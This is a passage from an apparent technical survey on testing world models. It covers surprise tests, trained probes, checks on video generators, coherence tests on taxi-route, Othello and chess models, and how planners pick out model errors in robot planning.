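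*Elements of World Knowledge* (EWoK; Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to knowledge about the world, with 4,374 items on subjects from social to physical relations. Each item, much like a set of four, combines two contexts, such as someone turning left or right, with two conclusions that each fit only one of the contexts. The model should assign a conclusion a higher probability after the context that fits it. Probabilities again gave better results than prompting for most models, and physical and spatial relations were among the hardest subjects.

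Both studies leave open whether post-training changes these results. Kauf and colleagues addressed this in a later paper, *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility in Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024). They found that probabilities were the more reliable measure in both base and instruction-tuned models. Post-training usually left the probabilities' sensitivity to plausibility unchanged and sometimes reduced it.

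These models all answered without reasoning at length first. A current model that reasons through the question can probably do better than its own word probabilities in some cases, particularly when an impossible ending is closely related to the rest of the sentence. For example, it might assign "medication" a higher probability than "guest" as the discoverer of a cure, but still answer after reasoning that only the guest could have discovered it. That correct answer would be little evidence of what the model predicts when it isn't asked a question.

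### Training a probe

A trained probe doesn't require the model to answer at all. The researcher keeps the model frozen, feeds its representations to a small classifier, and trains that classifier on labelled videos. Punzo and colleagues did this for six video models on IntPhys 2, training on 151 scenes, choosing settings on 51 and testing on another 51. They used three kinds of probe:

- a linear probe, which averages the representation over the whole video and takes a weighted sum of the result;
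- a small neural network, which starts from the same average but can combine its numbers in more complicated ways;
- an attentive probe, which receives the representation of every patch and moment separately and can learn to compare them.

The scores below use the strict rule for a set of four, under which guessing gives 17%.

| Model | Linear probe | Small network | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
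| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 39.9% | 58.8% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% |

VideoMAE comes last with the linear probe and first with the attentive one. VideoMAEv2 comes first with the linear probe but is well behind VideoMAE with the attentive one. So it makes little sense to ask which model's representations contain the most physics without specifying the probe. Some of the differences are noise, because each test scene is worth two percentage points and V-JEPA 2's attentive score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. But noise is unlikely to explain VideoMAE's gain of more than 40 points from the linear probe to the attentive one.

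A more flexible probe makes it harder to tell whether the knowledge was in the model or in the probe. Punzo and colleagues tested this by retraining the attentive probe with the labels shuffled within each scene. Its score fell to between 8% and 20%, about what guessing gives, so the probe can't succeed through flexibility alone. But it could still be relying on some irrelevant difference between possible and impossible videos, because shuffling also breaks the link between that difference and the labels.

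Shuffling the frames of the test videos lowered most of the attentive scores by 16 to 27 points but didn't change V-JEPA 2.1's. A probe that ignores the order of frames may still be using relevant evidence. If a ball is red in some frames and blue in others, something impossible has happened whatever the order. Repeating a single frame removes this evidence too, and it lowered every model's attentive score by at least 35 points.

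Punzo and colleagues got higher scores on Minimal Video Pairs, where V-JEPA scored 47.5% with a linear probe and 95.0% with an attentive one. More than half of the pairs they used come from InfLevel, and most of the rest from GRASP. When V-JEPA is scored by its surprise instead, it gets only about two thirds of the pairs in those benchmarks right, even with the most favourable settings. The probe was trained on nearly 3,000 pairs of the same types as the test pairs, so the 95% may show what V-JEPA has learned about physics, or what a classifier can learn from 3,000 examples using V-JEPA's features. Ai2 bans training on InfLevel because of this uncertainty.

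### Why the probe scores can't be ranked together

Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes on IntPhys 2 and tested them on scenes they hadn't seen. The probe classified 57.9% of videos correctly using V-JEPA 2's representations and 49.2% using VideoMAEv2's. A baseline probe trained on simple statistics, such as average colours and differences between frames, scored 50.0%. Each video appeared in four versions with different colours or brightness. With only the original version, V-JEPA 2 scored 54.8%, and its advantage over the simple statistics could have been due to chance. The same representations could be used to identify which of the four versions a video was with 97.7% accuracy.

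It would be a mistake to put the 57.9% next to the figures from Punzo and colleagues and conclude that V-JEPA 2 did better here than with their linear probe, where it got 38.6%. Hristov and colleagues count single videos, for which chance is 50%, instead of using the strict rule. The two rules can even disagree about which scene went better. Here are invented plausibility scores for two scenes, where a score above 0.5 means "possible":

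| | Possible videos | Impossible videos | Strict rule | Single videos correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.6 | pass | 2 of 4 |
| Scene B | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.45 and 0.1 | fail | 3 of 4 |

In scene A, the probe puts the videos in the right order but classifies all of them as possible. In scene B, it misclassifies only one video, but that is enough to put the videos in the wrong order. The strict rule depends only on the order within a scene, so differences between scenes don't affect it, while the single-video rule needs one threshold that works for every scene.

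Punzo and colleagues report both measures for one run of their attentive probe, and the two scores are far apart. With LTX-Video, the probe passed 43% of the sets and classified 64% of single videos correctly.

This may also explain part of an apparent contradiction about VideoMAEv2. With a linear probe, it scores at chance in Hristov and colleagues' experiment but passes three times as many sets as guessing would in Punzo and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the colour changes and the choice of layer. Punzo and colleagues report the result from the best layer for each model, and for LTX-Video the best of 40 combinations of layer and noise level. A fair comparison would use the same scenes, probe and rule.

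### Checking what the model generates

Models that produce video can show what they expect without any label or probe. For *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026), Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues filmed 62 real falls of a ball, a cube and a spinning top. They stopped each film either when someone released the object or when it hit the surface, and had six models continue it. The prompt described what had just happened but not what came next. Runway and Veo received only the last frame, and the others up to about half a second of video.

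People then marked whether and when each event occurred in the generated videos, with 48 clips for each model and starting point:

| Model | Object is released and then lands | Median delay before release | Object moves after an impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 94% | 1.73 s | 85% |
| Veo 3.1 | 94% | 0.94 s | 81% |
| Cosmos 3 | 33% | 0.23 s | 100% |
| PhyWorld | 31% | 0.22 s | 73% |
| MAGI-1 | 0% | too few releases | 36% |
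| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0% | no releases | 27% |

Cosmos-Predict 2.5 and MAGI-1 mostly left the object hanging. Runway and Veo nearly always made it fall, but often much too late. Only 23% of Runway's clips and 54% of Veo's contained a release within the first second. This may be partly because the single frame doesn't show how the hand was moving. In 17 of the clips that started at an impact, Veo dropped the object again instead of showing what happened after the landing.

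When an object did fall, it usually took about as long as a real one. The median fall lasted 0.21 seconds for Veo and 0.25 for Runway, compared with 0.20 in the recordings. But the objects accelerated at an average of only 4.5 metres per second squared in Veo's videos and 5.4 in Runway's, about half the true value of 9.8. Cosmos 3 came closest with an average of 8.1, but its individual falls varied so much that the average means little. A tester who checked only one of these measures could easily misjudge a model.

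The recorded outcome isn't always the only reasonable one, so the researchers asked 15 people to predict what would happen from the last frame. Their predictions matched what the object first did in the recording 61% of the time after a release, but only 47% of the time after an impact. In one film, 27% of people correctly predicted that a cube would stay where it landed, while 40% predicted what Cosmos 3 and Runway generated. Scoring those two models as wrong would penalise them for a prediction that more people made than the correct one.

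More complicated events give models more opportunities for error. Zhang and colleagues had five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, continue real scenes from their first frame and a caption. People found at least one physical error in 83% of the third-person videos and 94% of the first-person ones. Since a single error counts against a whole video, the models could still have gotten most of the physics right.

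### Why the tests disagree

V-JEPA 2's surprise scores close to chance on IntPhys 2, yet probes can separate possible from impossible videos using its representations. Both results can hold because a probe uses only what distinguishes the two kinds of video, while the prediction error adds up every difference between prediction and observation, most of which is unrelated to the violation. The encoder may also represent information that the predictor never uses. When it encodes the whole video, its input includes the actual outcome, which the predictor has to predict in advance. For example, a probe can use a representation that the ball is gone, even if that representation didn't help the model predict that the ball would stay.

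To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the model's predictions change too. Lepori and colleagues did this with language models. They added a direction for impossible events to the models' internal activations, and the models produced stranger sentences.

Timing errors can also make a model fail a surprise test but pass a test of the outcomes it generates. Suppose a model predicts that a released ball will hang in the air for a second before falling. The ball would fall in the model's continuation, and a person would probably accept that as correct. In a surprise test, the same prediction would give a large error for a real ball that falls at once and a small error for one that hangs in the air for the first second, so the model would fail.

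Question-based tests differ from the others because the model receives the whole video before it answers and can reason about it. This helps when the aim is to judge a finished video, but is less relevant for a planner, which needs a prediction before the event happens.

### Choosing a test

The choice depends mostly on how the model will be used:

- To find out whether a world model's own predictions respect a physical rule, use surprise on matched pairs, with controls for path and appearance. If the predictions can be turned into video or positions, check the outcomes as well, because a model can prefer the possible event of two and still predict it badly.
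- To choose a model that will check videos for errors, ask questions about the kind of video it will have to check. Report how many impossible events it misses and how many possible ones it rejects, and ask when the violation happened and what was wrong.
- To decide whether a new detector could be built on top of a frozen model, train a probe. Start with a linear one, test it on types of event that it wasn't trained on, and compare it with a probe trained on simple visual statistics.
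- To test a video generator as a simulator, stop real recordings just before the consequence and record separately whether it happens, when it starts and how the object moves.

Outsiders usually can't obtain a closed model's representations or prediction errors, so they are left with asking it questions or examining the outcomes it generates. When the model is open, running several tests on the same scenes can help explain a failure. If a probe succeeds where surprise fails, a better way of reading the model may be enough to fix the problem. If both fail and the model also can't answer simple questions about where the ball is, it may not have detected the ball.

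## Testing whether the world model is coherent

A surprise test checks a model's predictions in a few chosen situations. Planning also depends on whether the model keeps track of the situation it is in, however that situation came about. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as coherent if it meets two requirements. The model must allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same situation (compression), and it must distinguish between histories that lead to different situations (distinction).

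### A door at the end of a corridor

Suppose a robot learns how often someone has opened and closed a door, walks 99 steps along a corridor to reach it, and then makes one last move. If the door is open, the robot can go through it or close it. If the door is closed, the robot can only open it. Here are two invented models of this small world:

| What happened to the door | Legal last moves | A model that ignores the door allows | A model that mishandles reopened doors allows |
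|---|---|---|---|
| opened | go through, close | go through | go through, close |
| opened, closed | open | go through | open |
| opened, closed, opened | go through, close | go through | go through |

A common test checks whether the move a model rates most probable is legal. If half the doors are closed, the model that ignores the door makes one illegal prediction in every 200 moves, so it scores 99.5%. The other model scores 100%, provided it rates going through an open door as more probable than closing it.

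Neither model is coherent. The model that ignores the door fails distinction because it treats open and closed doors alike. The other model distinguishes open doors from closed ones but fails compression, because it rules out closing a reopened door even though that door is in the same situation as one opened once.

To put this in symbols, let q(h) be the situation after history h, and let L(h) be the set of continuations the model allows after h. The model is coherent if, for every two histories,

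$$L(h) = L(h') \iff q(h) = q(h')$$

A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count one as allowed only if every step has a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

The continuations have to be long enough to tell two situations apart, because different situations may allow the same moves for a long time. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players fill the whole board. With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability makes a legal prediction for more than 99% of boards, although it has no information about the board. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if its predicted next moves are exactly right after every history. But a model that is right 99% of the time may still be far from recovering them.

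A coherent model can still be wrong. One that swapped open and closed doors would meet both requirements and get every last move wrong.

### Taxi routes, Othello and seating puzzles

To test compression, Vafa and colleagues pick a situation and two histories that lead to it. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also allows them after the other. The model fails if it rejects even one. To test distinction, they pick two different situations and look at continuations that are legal in only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

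The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One set of routes used the shortest paths, another used the shortest paths with varying traffic, and a third used random walks. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's move with a random legal one.

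| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision, recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of moves | Detour at 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 10% | 35%, 20% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| shortest paths with traffic | 5% | 37%, 24% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| random walks | 50% | 99%, 100% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

Nearly 100% of each model's top predictions were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

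The results for the board game Othello were more encouraging. A model trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 98%, though one trained on championship games scored 0%. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of each model's moves, the synthetic-games model finished 97% of games without an illegal move, while the championship model finished only 5%. Experts rarely make bad moves, so a model trained on their games has little chance to learn the difference between a bad move and an illegal one. Next-move training can evidently produce a nearly coherent model if the data cover enough of the game.

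The researchers also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 21%. It often accepted a statement after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that allowed the same seating arrangements. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 53%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current ones would do. The test can also fail a model for occasional random mistakes, because it compared the model's two answers for each of five further statements, and one disagreement was enough to fail. If a model represented the seating arrangements correctly but gave a wrong yes or no at random 10% of the time, its two answers for a statement would agree 82% of the time, and it would pass in only 0.82⁵ ≈ 37% of the situations.

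### Later work on these failures

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested what models rely on when they learn a new task from limited data. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should do this easily. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law of gravity, and some didn't involve distance.

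Othello models in the same study tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves. When one model had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This kind of failure to distinguish boards is easy to miss in a test that checks only the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit result came from how the model was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it couldn't have found the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions the model saw in training. With a long context, their transformer predicted orbits by fitting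 ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

The most direct reply, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), found an accurate map inside the random-walk taxi model. The researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's representations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also uses this information. When they replaced the representation of the taxi's position with that of another intersection in 200 scenes, the model chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time.

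According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes illegal moves because it loses track of its location on unusual routes, especially late in a route when the destination is still far away. Representations of different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current one weakens, the signal for another can replace it. In all 146 pairs of histories they examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, they could read the correct shared intersection after both histories. Moving the destination further away while keeping the same histories lowered the compression score from 98% to 17%. The failures therefore seem to arise during the long continuations.

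This is a good argument against inferring a bad map from bad routes, but the routes are still wrong for anyone who has to rely on them. It also doesn't work for the models trained on shortest paths, where the researchers could read only 13% to 17% of intersections with the same accuracy.

### What a surprise test samples

Whether a world model is coherent depends on every pair of histories and every continuation, but a surprise test covers only a few histories. For each history, the tester chooses one forbidden continuation and one permitted continuation.

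A coherent and accurate model should pass if the score measures probability. After history h, it gives the possible event x some probability and the impossible event y none, so

$$-\log P(y \mid h) > -\log P(x \mid h)$$

for any pair the tester chooses. A real model gives impossible events a small probability instead of zero, and this can matter. Suppose that the possible event takes two unlikely steps, each with a probability of 0.02, and that the impossible event takes one likely step (0.9) and one forbidden step (0.005). The forbidden step is below the 1% threshold, so the model has the rules right by the standard of Vafa and colleagues. But it gives the possible event a probability of 0.0004 and the impossible one 0.0045, so it fails the surprise test. Matched pairs reduce this risk because their possible events are usually ordinary ones.

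Even an accurate model can fail a test scored by prediction error when an event has two normal outcomes. For example, a ball dropped onto a wedge can fall to either side.

An incoherent model can still pass, partly because its mistake may be to rule out events that are possible. The model that mishandles reopened doors would still be correctly surprised when a robot walks through a closed door. A tester would find its mistake only if the possible events included a robot closing a reopened door.

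The other reason is that good results apply only to situations like those tested. If a model passes all of 500 independent pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 0.6% of pairs drawn in the same way (3 divided by 500). Pairs chosen differently may give very different results. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, show this with 24 chess models. One of them, trained on ten million random games, made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then had it play against different opponents, all of which made only legal moves:

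| How the opponent chose its moves | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| the move the model itself rated most probable | 17% |
| at random | 67% |
| to make an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97% |

Each of the 24 models made at least one illegal move. This method checks only the move the model makes, so it also avoids the probability threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity criticise as arbitrary.

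A failed surprise test shows that something is wrong, but usually not what. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, the screen lifts, and the model is no more surprised by an empty stage than by the ball. There are several possible explanations:

- The model treats a screen with a ball behind it like a screen with nothing behind it, which is a failure of distinction.
- The model keeps track of the ball but has learned a wrong rule, for example that hidden objects disappear. It could be perfectly coherent and fail every such pair.
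- The model has learned the right rule but loses track of the ball in this scene, much as the taxi model loses its place.
- The score depends on something else, such as the ball's path or how hard the scene is to predict.

Reading the ball's position from the model's representations while the ball is hidden would help separate these explanations. If the representations contain the position and the model still predicts an empty stage, the cause is more likely a wrong rule or a failure to use the information.

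### Inside V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 predicts representations, so it has no list of allowed moves to compare. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) adapts the idea to models of this kind. Once such a model has enough context, two situations with the same representation must really be the same:

$$z = z' \;\Rightarrow\; s = s'$$

Here z is the representation and s is the true situation. This is the distinction requirement, applied to representations instead of continuations.

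Nobody seems to have tested V-JEPA 2 for coherence in this sense, but *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied how its encoder represents physics. The researchers trained probes on each layer to classify IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. Probes on early layers performed close to chance. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. The researchers also trained new predictors on representations from different layers, and those using the middle layers did best on the IntPhys surprise test.

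They then made videos of a single ball moving in different directions and at different speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the model, where the possible and impossible videos also became separable. If V-JEPA 2 worked like a video game's physics engine, it might compute the direction of motion once and reuse it to determine whether an event is possible. Information about direction and information about possibility would then probably overlap in the representation.

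Joseph and colleagues found almost no overlap between the parts of the representation that separate possible from impossible videos and those that encode direction of motion or speed. The average angle was about 69° for direction and 81° for speed, where 90° would mean no overlap. The overlap was no larger than chance would produce. In one layer, information about direction of motion occupied 128 of the 1,024 dimensions, so an unrelated vector would have an expected overlap of 12.5%. The measured overlap was 13%.

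The two abilities do seem to depend on some of the same processing. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different patches and moments. In the layers where the two abilities appear, some attention is unusually local, drawing mostly on nearby patches and frames. The researchers blocked this local attention and ran the probes again:

| Local attention blocked | Direction of motion (R², where 1 is perfect) | Possible or impossible | Recognising objects in photographs |
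|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| to nearby patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| to nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| to both, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Performance fell much more on both physical tasks than on object recognition, but the two tasks were affected differently. Blocking attention to nearby moments reduced accuracy at judging whether an event was possible almost to chance, but left direction fairly readable. Blocking both kinds of attention over a shorter range harmed direction most.

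Joseph and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 uses shared processing to build separate representations for different physical tasks, instead of having one physics engine with a compact set of variables. This is plausible, but the angles are fairly weak evidence for it. A physics engine could use the direction of motion to calculate that an event is impossible and then store the result elsewhere. Direction is also irrelevant to some IntPhys violations, such as a cube turning into a cone.

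The probes may also have learned to detect the change in noise in the original IntPhys videos, which doesn't require information about the direction of motion. Even if the representations are separate, this doesn't make the model incoherent. Coherence depends on whether the model treats the same situations alike, not on where it stores each fact.

The experiments also don't show whether the model uses what the probes find. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to answer this by changing the representations of VideoMAE. Alam trained a probe to classify IntPhys videos and then added the probe's weights to the representation. Adding a large enough multiple of the weights made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify every one as possible.

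This had to happen whatever the model had learned. If a linear probe with weights w scores a representation f as w · f + b, adding α units in the direction of w gives

$$w \cdot \left(f + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) + b = (w \cdot f + b) + \alpha\|w\|$$

so a large enough α always changes the answer. Alam also reports that the change had no effect when made in layers 6 to 11, and takes this as evidence that the relevant information is in the earlier layers. But the probe read layer 5, which later layers can't influence. The probe was only about 70% accurate, and almost equally accurate at the first layer tested.

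Alam didn't measure any change in what the model predicts. A better experiment would change V-JEPA 2's representation of a scene and check whether the prediction error changes as expected. The taxi experiment by Beckmann and colleagues is more convincing than Alam's because it changed its model's next move.

### Surprise tests aimed at coherence

A surprise test would bear more directly on coherence if it reached the same violation by several histories. Take the ball and the screen again, and let S be the surprise at an empty stage minus the surprise at a ball. It should be positive if the ball is behind the screen and negative if it isn't. Here are invented results for one model:

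| What happened before the screen lifts | Is the ball behind the screen? | S |
|---|---|---|
| the ball rolled in from the left | yes | 3.0 |
| the ball rolled in from the right | yes | 2.9 |
| the ball rolled in, out and in again | yes | −0.4 |
| the ball rolled in and out | no | −2.5 |

An ordinary set of four might use only the history in which the ball rolls in from the left and the one in which it rolls in and out, and the model would get both pairs right. The model's incoherence shows up when the ball rolls in twice. If S is a difference in surprisal, a coherent and accurate model would give the same value of S for all three histories that leave the ball behind the screen.

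The tester has to make sure that these histories lead to the same situation, with the ball at rest in the same place. Each full history also has to fit in the model's context. Otherwise, the model may fail only because the ball's last movement is no longer in its context.

Testing distinction requires the opposite design, in which two different situations look the same. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) does this for models that predict what a computer screen will show after an action. It pairs histories that end with identical screens but different hidden states, so that the same action has different results. For instance, "paste" inserts whatever the user last copied, which the screen may not show. A surprise test could show the model both results after each history and check whether it is more surprised by the wrong one.

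When a model's internal states are available, a tester can compare them directly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) measures how similar these states are when different routes reach the same position with the same goal. Training models to predict more steps ahead made these states more similar, but increased similarity only slightly when the position or goal differed. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to group situations by their legal next moves, since training to predict further ahead encourages a model to distinguish situations that share those moves. Similar internal states don't guarantee the same predictions, so comparing them can't replace testing the model's predictions.

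A tester can also keep the event the same and change how it looks. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) calls the ability to handle such changes counterfactual physical consistency. The researchers rendered falls, collisions, and objects passing behind others, and varied the camera position, the surroundings, and the object's type and appearance. Open video generators then continued each scene from a single frame or a five-frame clip. Because several outcomes may be physically possible, the researchers compared each generated video with three simulated versions and used the best match.

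MiniMax-H3 had the highest success rate, at 36%, and most models were below 20%. A video had to pass every check on motion, appearance, shape, background and physical plausibility, so many failed at least partly for reasons other than physics. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated how much video quality varied between versions of an event, relative to how much it varied between random seeds for the same version. Changing an object's appearance usually had the least effect. Changing the surroundings or the camera position had large effects, even though moving the camera doesn't alter the event. MiniMax-H3 was the most consistent model when the object or its appearance changed, but it was highly sensitive to changes in the camera position and surroundings.

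CRONOS measures whether video quality stays the same, not whether the predicted events do. A generator that failed equally badly from every angle would count as perfectly consistent. In practice, more successful models also tended to be more consistent.

A surprise test on the same kind of scenes could measure more directly how consistent a model's predictions are. The tester would film a possible and an impossible outcome from several angles and check that the impossible one is more surprising to the model from each angle. Camera position and colour should not change which outcome is more surprising. Changing the object or surroundings may change what is possible, so the tester would have to work out the right answer again for each version.

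## Using surprise to judge and monitor planning

When a robot plans with a world model, the planner chooses which situations the model must predict, and it favours those with the best predicted outcomes. These situations may look nothing like the matched pairs that testers use. Surprise becomes more useful once the robot moves, because each new camera image shows how far off the last prediction was.

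### How a planner uses a world model

For each planning problem, Maes and colleagues gave LeWorldModel a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal, such as the T-shaped block of PushT in its final position. The search for a plan then goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns both pictures into representations.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences. Each covers five prediction steps of five small actions, or 25 actions in all.
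3. For every sequence, the model predicts the representation after the first step, uses it to predict the next one, and so on to the fifth.
4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, which is the squared distance between the last predicted representation and that of the goal.
5. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, computes their mean and spread, and draws 300 new sequences around that mean. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to 30 rounds in PushT and 10 in the other environments.
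6. The dot or robot arm carries out the final mean sequence. If it hasn't reached the goal, the planner starts again from a new picture.

With this search, called the cross-entropy method, LeWorldModel solved 96% of the PushT problems, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. It computed each plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. But these success rates depend on both the model and the search method. The same model solved only 26% of the problems when Maes and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which adjusts the actions little by little to lower the cost.

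Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used the same kind of search on real robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The planner looked one step ahead, and the robot took a new picture after every action. Each action took about 16 seconds to compute. Across 20 trials per task, the arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25%, and it picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65%. For picking and placing, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. They had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. They also note that predictions become less accurate the further ahead the model looks.

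V-JEPA 2 scores close to chance on IntPhys 2 but has been used to plan a robot arm's movements, so a poor result on a surprise test doesn't rule out useful planning. The robot used a new predictor trained on robot data, and because the system received a new image of the scene after every short movement, it had little need to keep track of hidden objects.

### Why test averages say little about plans

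The cost of a plan looks much like a surprise score, but it compares the prediction with something else:

$$\text{cost} = \|\hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2 \qquad \text{surprise} = \|\hat z_H - z_H\|^2$$

Here ẑ_H is the representation the model predicts for the end of the plan, and z_H is the representation of what the camera shows when the plan is over. Before the robot moves, there is no z_H. A low cost means that the model predicts success, but the prediction may be wrong.

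A model whose predictions were good on average in earlier tests may still produce bad plans, because a planner doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose that 300 candidate plans are equally good, and that the model's cost estimates are right on average but have independent errors that follow a bell curve. The plan with the lowest predicted cost will then look, on average, about 2.9 standard deviations better than it is, even though a test on randomly chosen plans would find an average error of zero.

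Rare, large errors cause a similar problem. Let p be the share of candidate plans that look good only because of a model error. The probability that N independent candidates include at least one such plan is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each candidate plan has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 300 does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A model that passes 500 matched pairs may still fail about 0.6% of similar ones. If candidate plans went wrong at that rate, 300 of them would include a flawed one about 84% of the time.

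The calculation assumes that every candidate has the same chance of being flawed and that the flaws are independent. At best, this describes the first round of the search. In later rounds, the planner draws candidates near the best ones from the previous round, so they tend to share flaws. In the extreme case, where all 300 candidates share a flaw or none has one, the probability is only 1%.

The 95% figure is also not the chance that the final plan fails. A flawed candidate first has to beat the sound ones on predicted cost, and the planner averages the best 30, which limits the influence of any single candidate. But the search also has many rounds in which it can move towards a flaw. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes this risk as the search repeatedly returning to action sequences where the model's error is favourable.

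### Good surprise results, worse plans

LeWorldModel passed its surprise test in TwoRoom, yet it planned worse there than both of its rivals. A comparison with DINO-WM over three environments shows how loosely the two kinds of result are connected:

| Environment | What raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly | What raised DINO-WM's surprise significantly | Which planned better |
|---|---|---|---|
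| TwoRoom | teleporting | teleporting and colour | DINO-WM |
| PushT | teleporting | teleporting and colour | LeWorldModel |
| OGBench-Cube | teleporting | neither | DINO-WM, slightly |

LeWorldModel has the cleaner surprise result in every row, but it plans better in only one. In OGBench-Cube, DINO-WM's surprise didn't rise significantly even when the cube jumped to a random place, yet DINO-WM was slightly better than LeWorldModel at getting the cube to its goal.

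*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) lists success rates on TwoRoom of 100% for DINO-WM and 97% for PLDM. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured 85% for LeWorldModel. These figures come from separate experiments, so the gap is approximate.

Maes and colleagues suggest that TwoRoom is too simple for their training method, which pushes the representations to fill a space of 192 dimensions when the scene varies in only a few. But LeWorldModel's representation doesn't seem to have lost information about where the dot is, since a linear probe could read the dot's position from it as accurately as from PLDM's. The problem may therefore be in how LeWorldModel predicts movement, or in the search.

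Tian and colleagues found that more accurate predictions didn't help either. They recalculated some of the averages that LeWorldModel uses to scale its numbers, which lowered its error on held-out TwoRoom data from 0.066 to 0.012. The share of problems solved by a single plan hardly changed (77% before and 76% after).

### When a longer search makes plans worse

To test whether planners pick out model errors, Tian and colleagues let them search for 30 rounds and ran the current plan in a simulator after each round. Their clearest case is DINO-WM on Wall, another task in which an agent has to find its way through a door. The plan worked in 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

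The researchers call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. On Wall, the final plan failed in 52% of the problems that the planner had already solved in an earlier round. With LeWorldModel, this share was 47% for a two-jointed arm that has to match a target pose, 16% for OGBench-Cube, 8% for PushT and 7% for TwoRoom. With DINO-WM, it was 0% for PushT.

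The model's own predictions didn't reveal which plans were bad. On Wall, the predicted final states of all but one adversarial plan were as close to the training data as real pictures are. Predicted cost was also almost useless as a warning. When a failed plan was paired with a successful one, predicted cost correctly identified the failure 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on OGBench-Cube.

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and its average error on held-out data looked normal. The planner then found plans that seemed to work only because the model underestimated the agent's movement. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

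They also found a partial repair that leaves the world model unchanged. A small network g looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action between them. The planner then adds a penalty for any mismatch with the planned action:

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\right\|^2$$

where H is the number of prediction steps and s(a_t) is the sum of the five small actions in step t. Suppose a plan asks for a large push, but the model predicts the kind of change that a small push usually causes. The penalty counts this against the plan. It raised success on Wall to 76% and on OGBench-Cube from 64% to 79%. On tasks where the planner rarely lost solved problems, it brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

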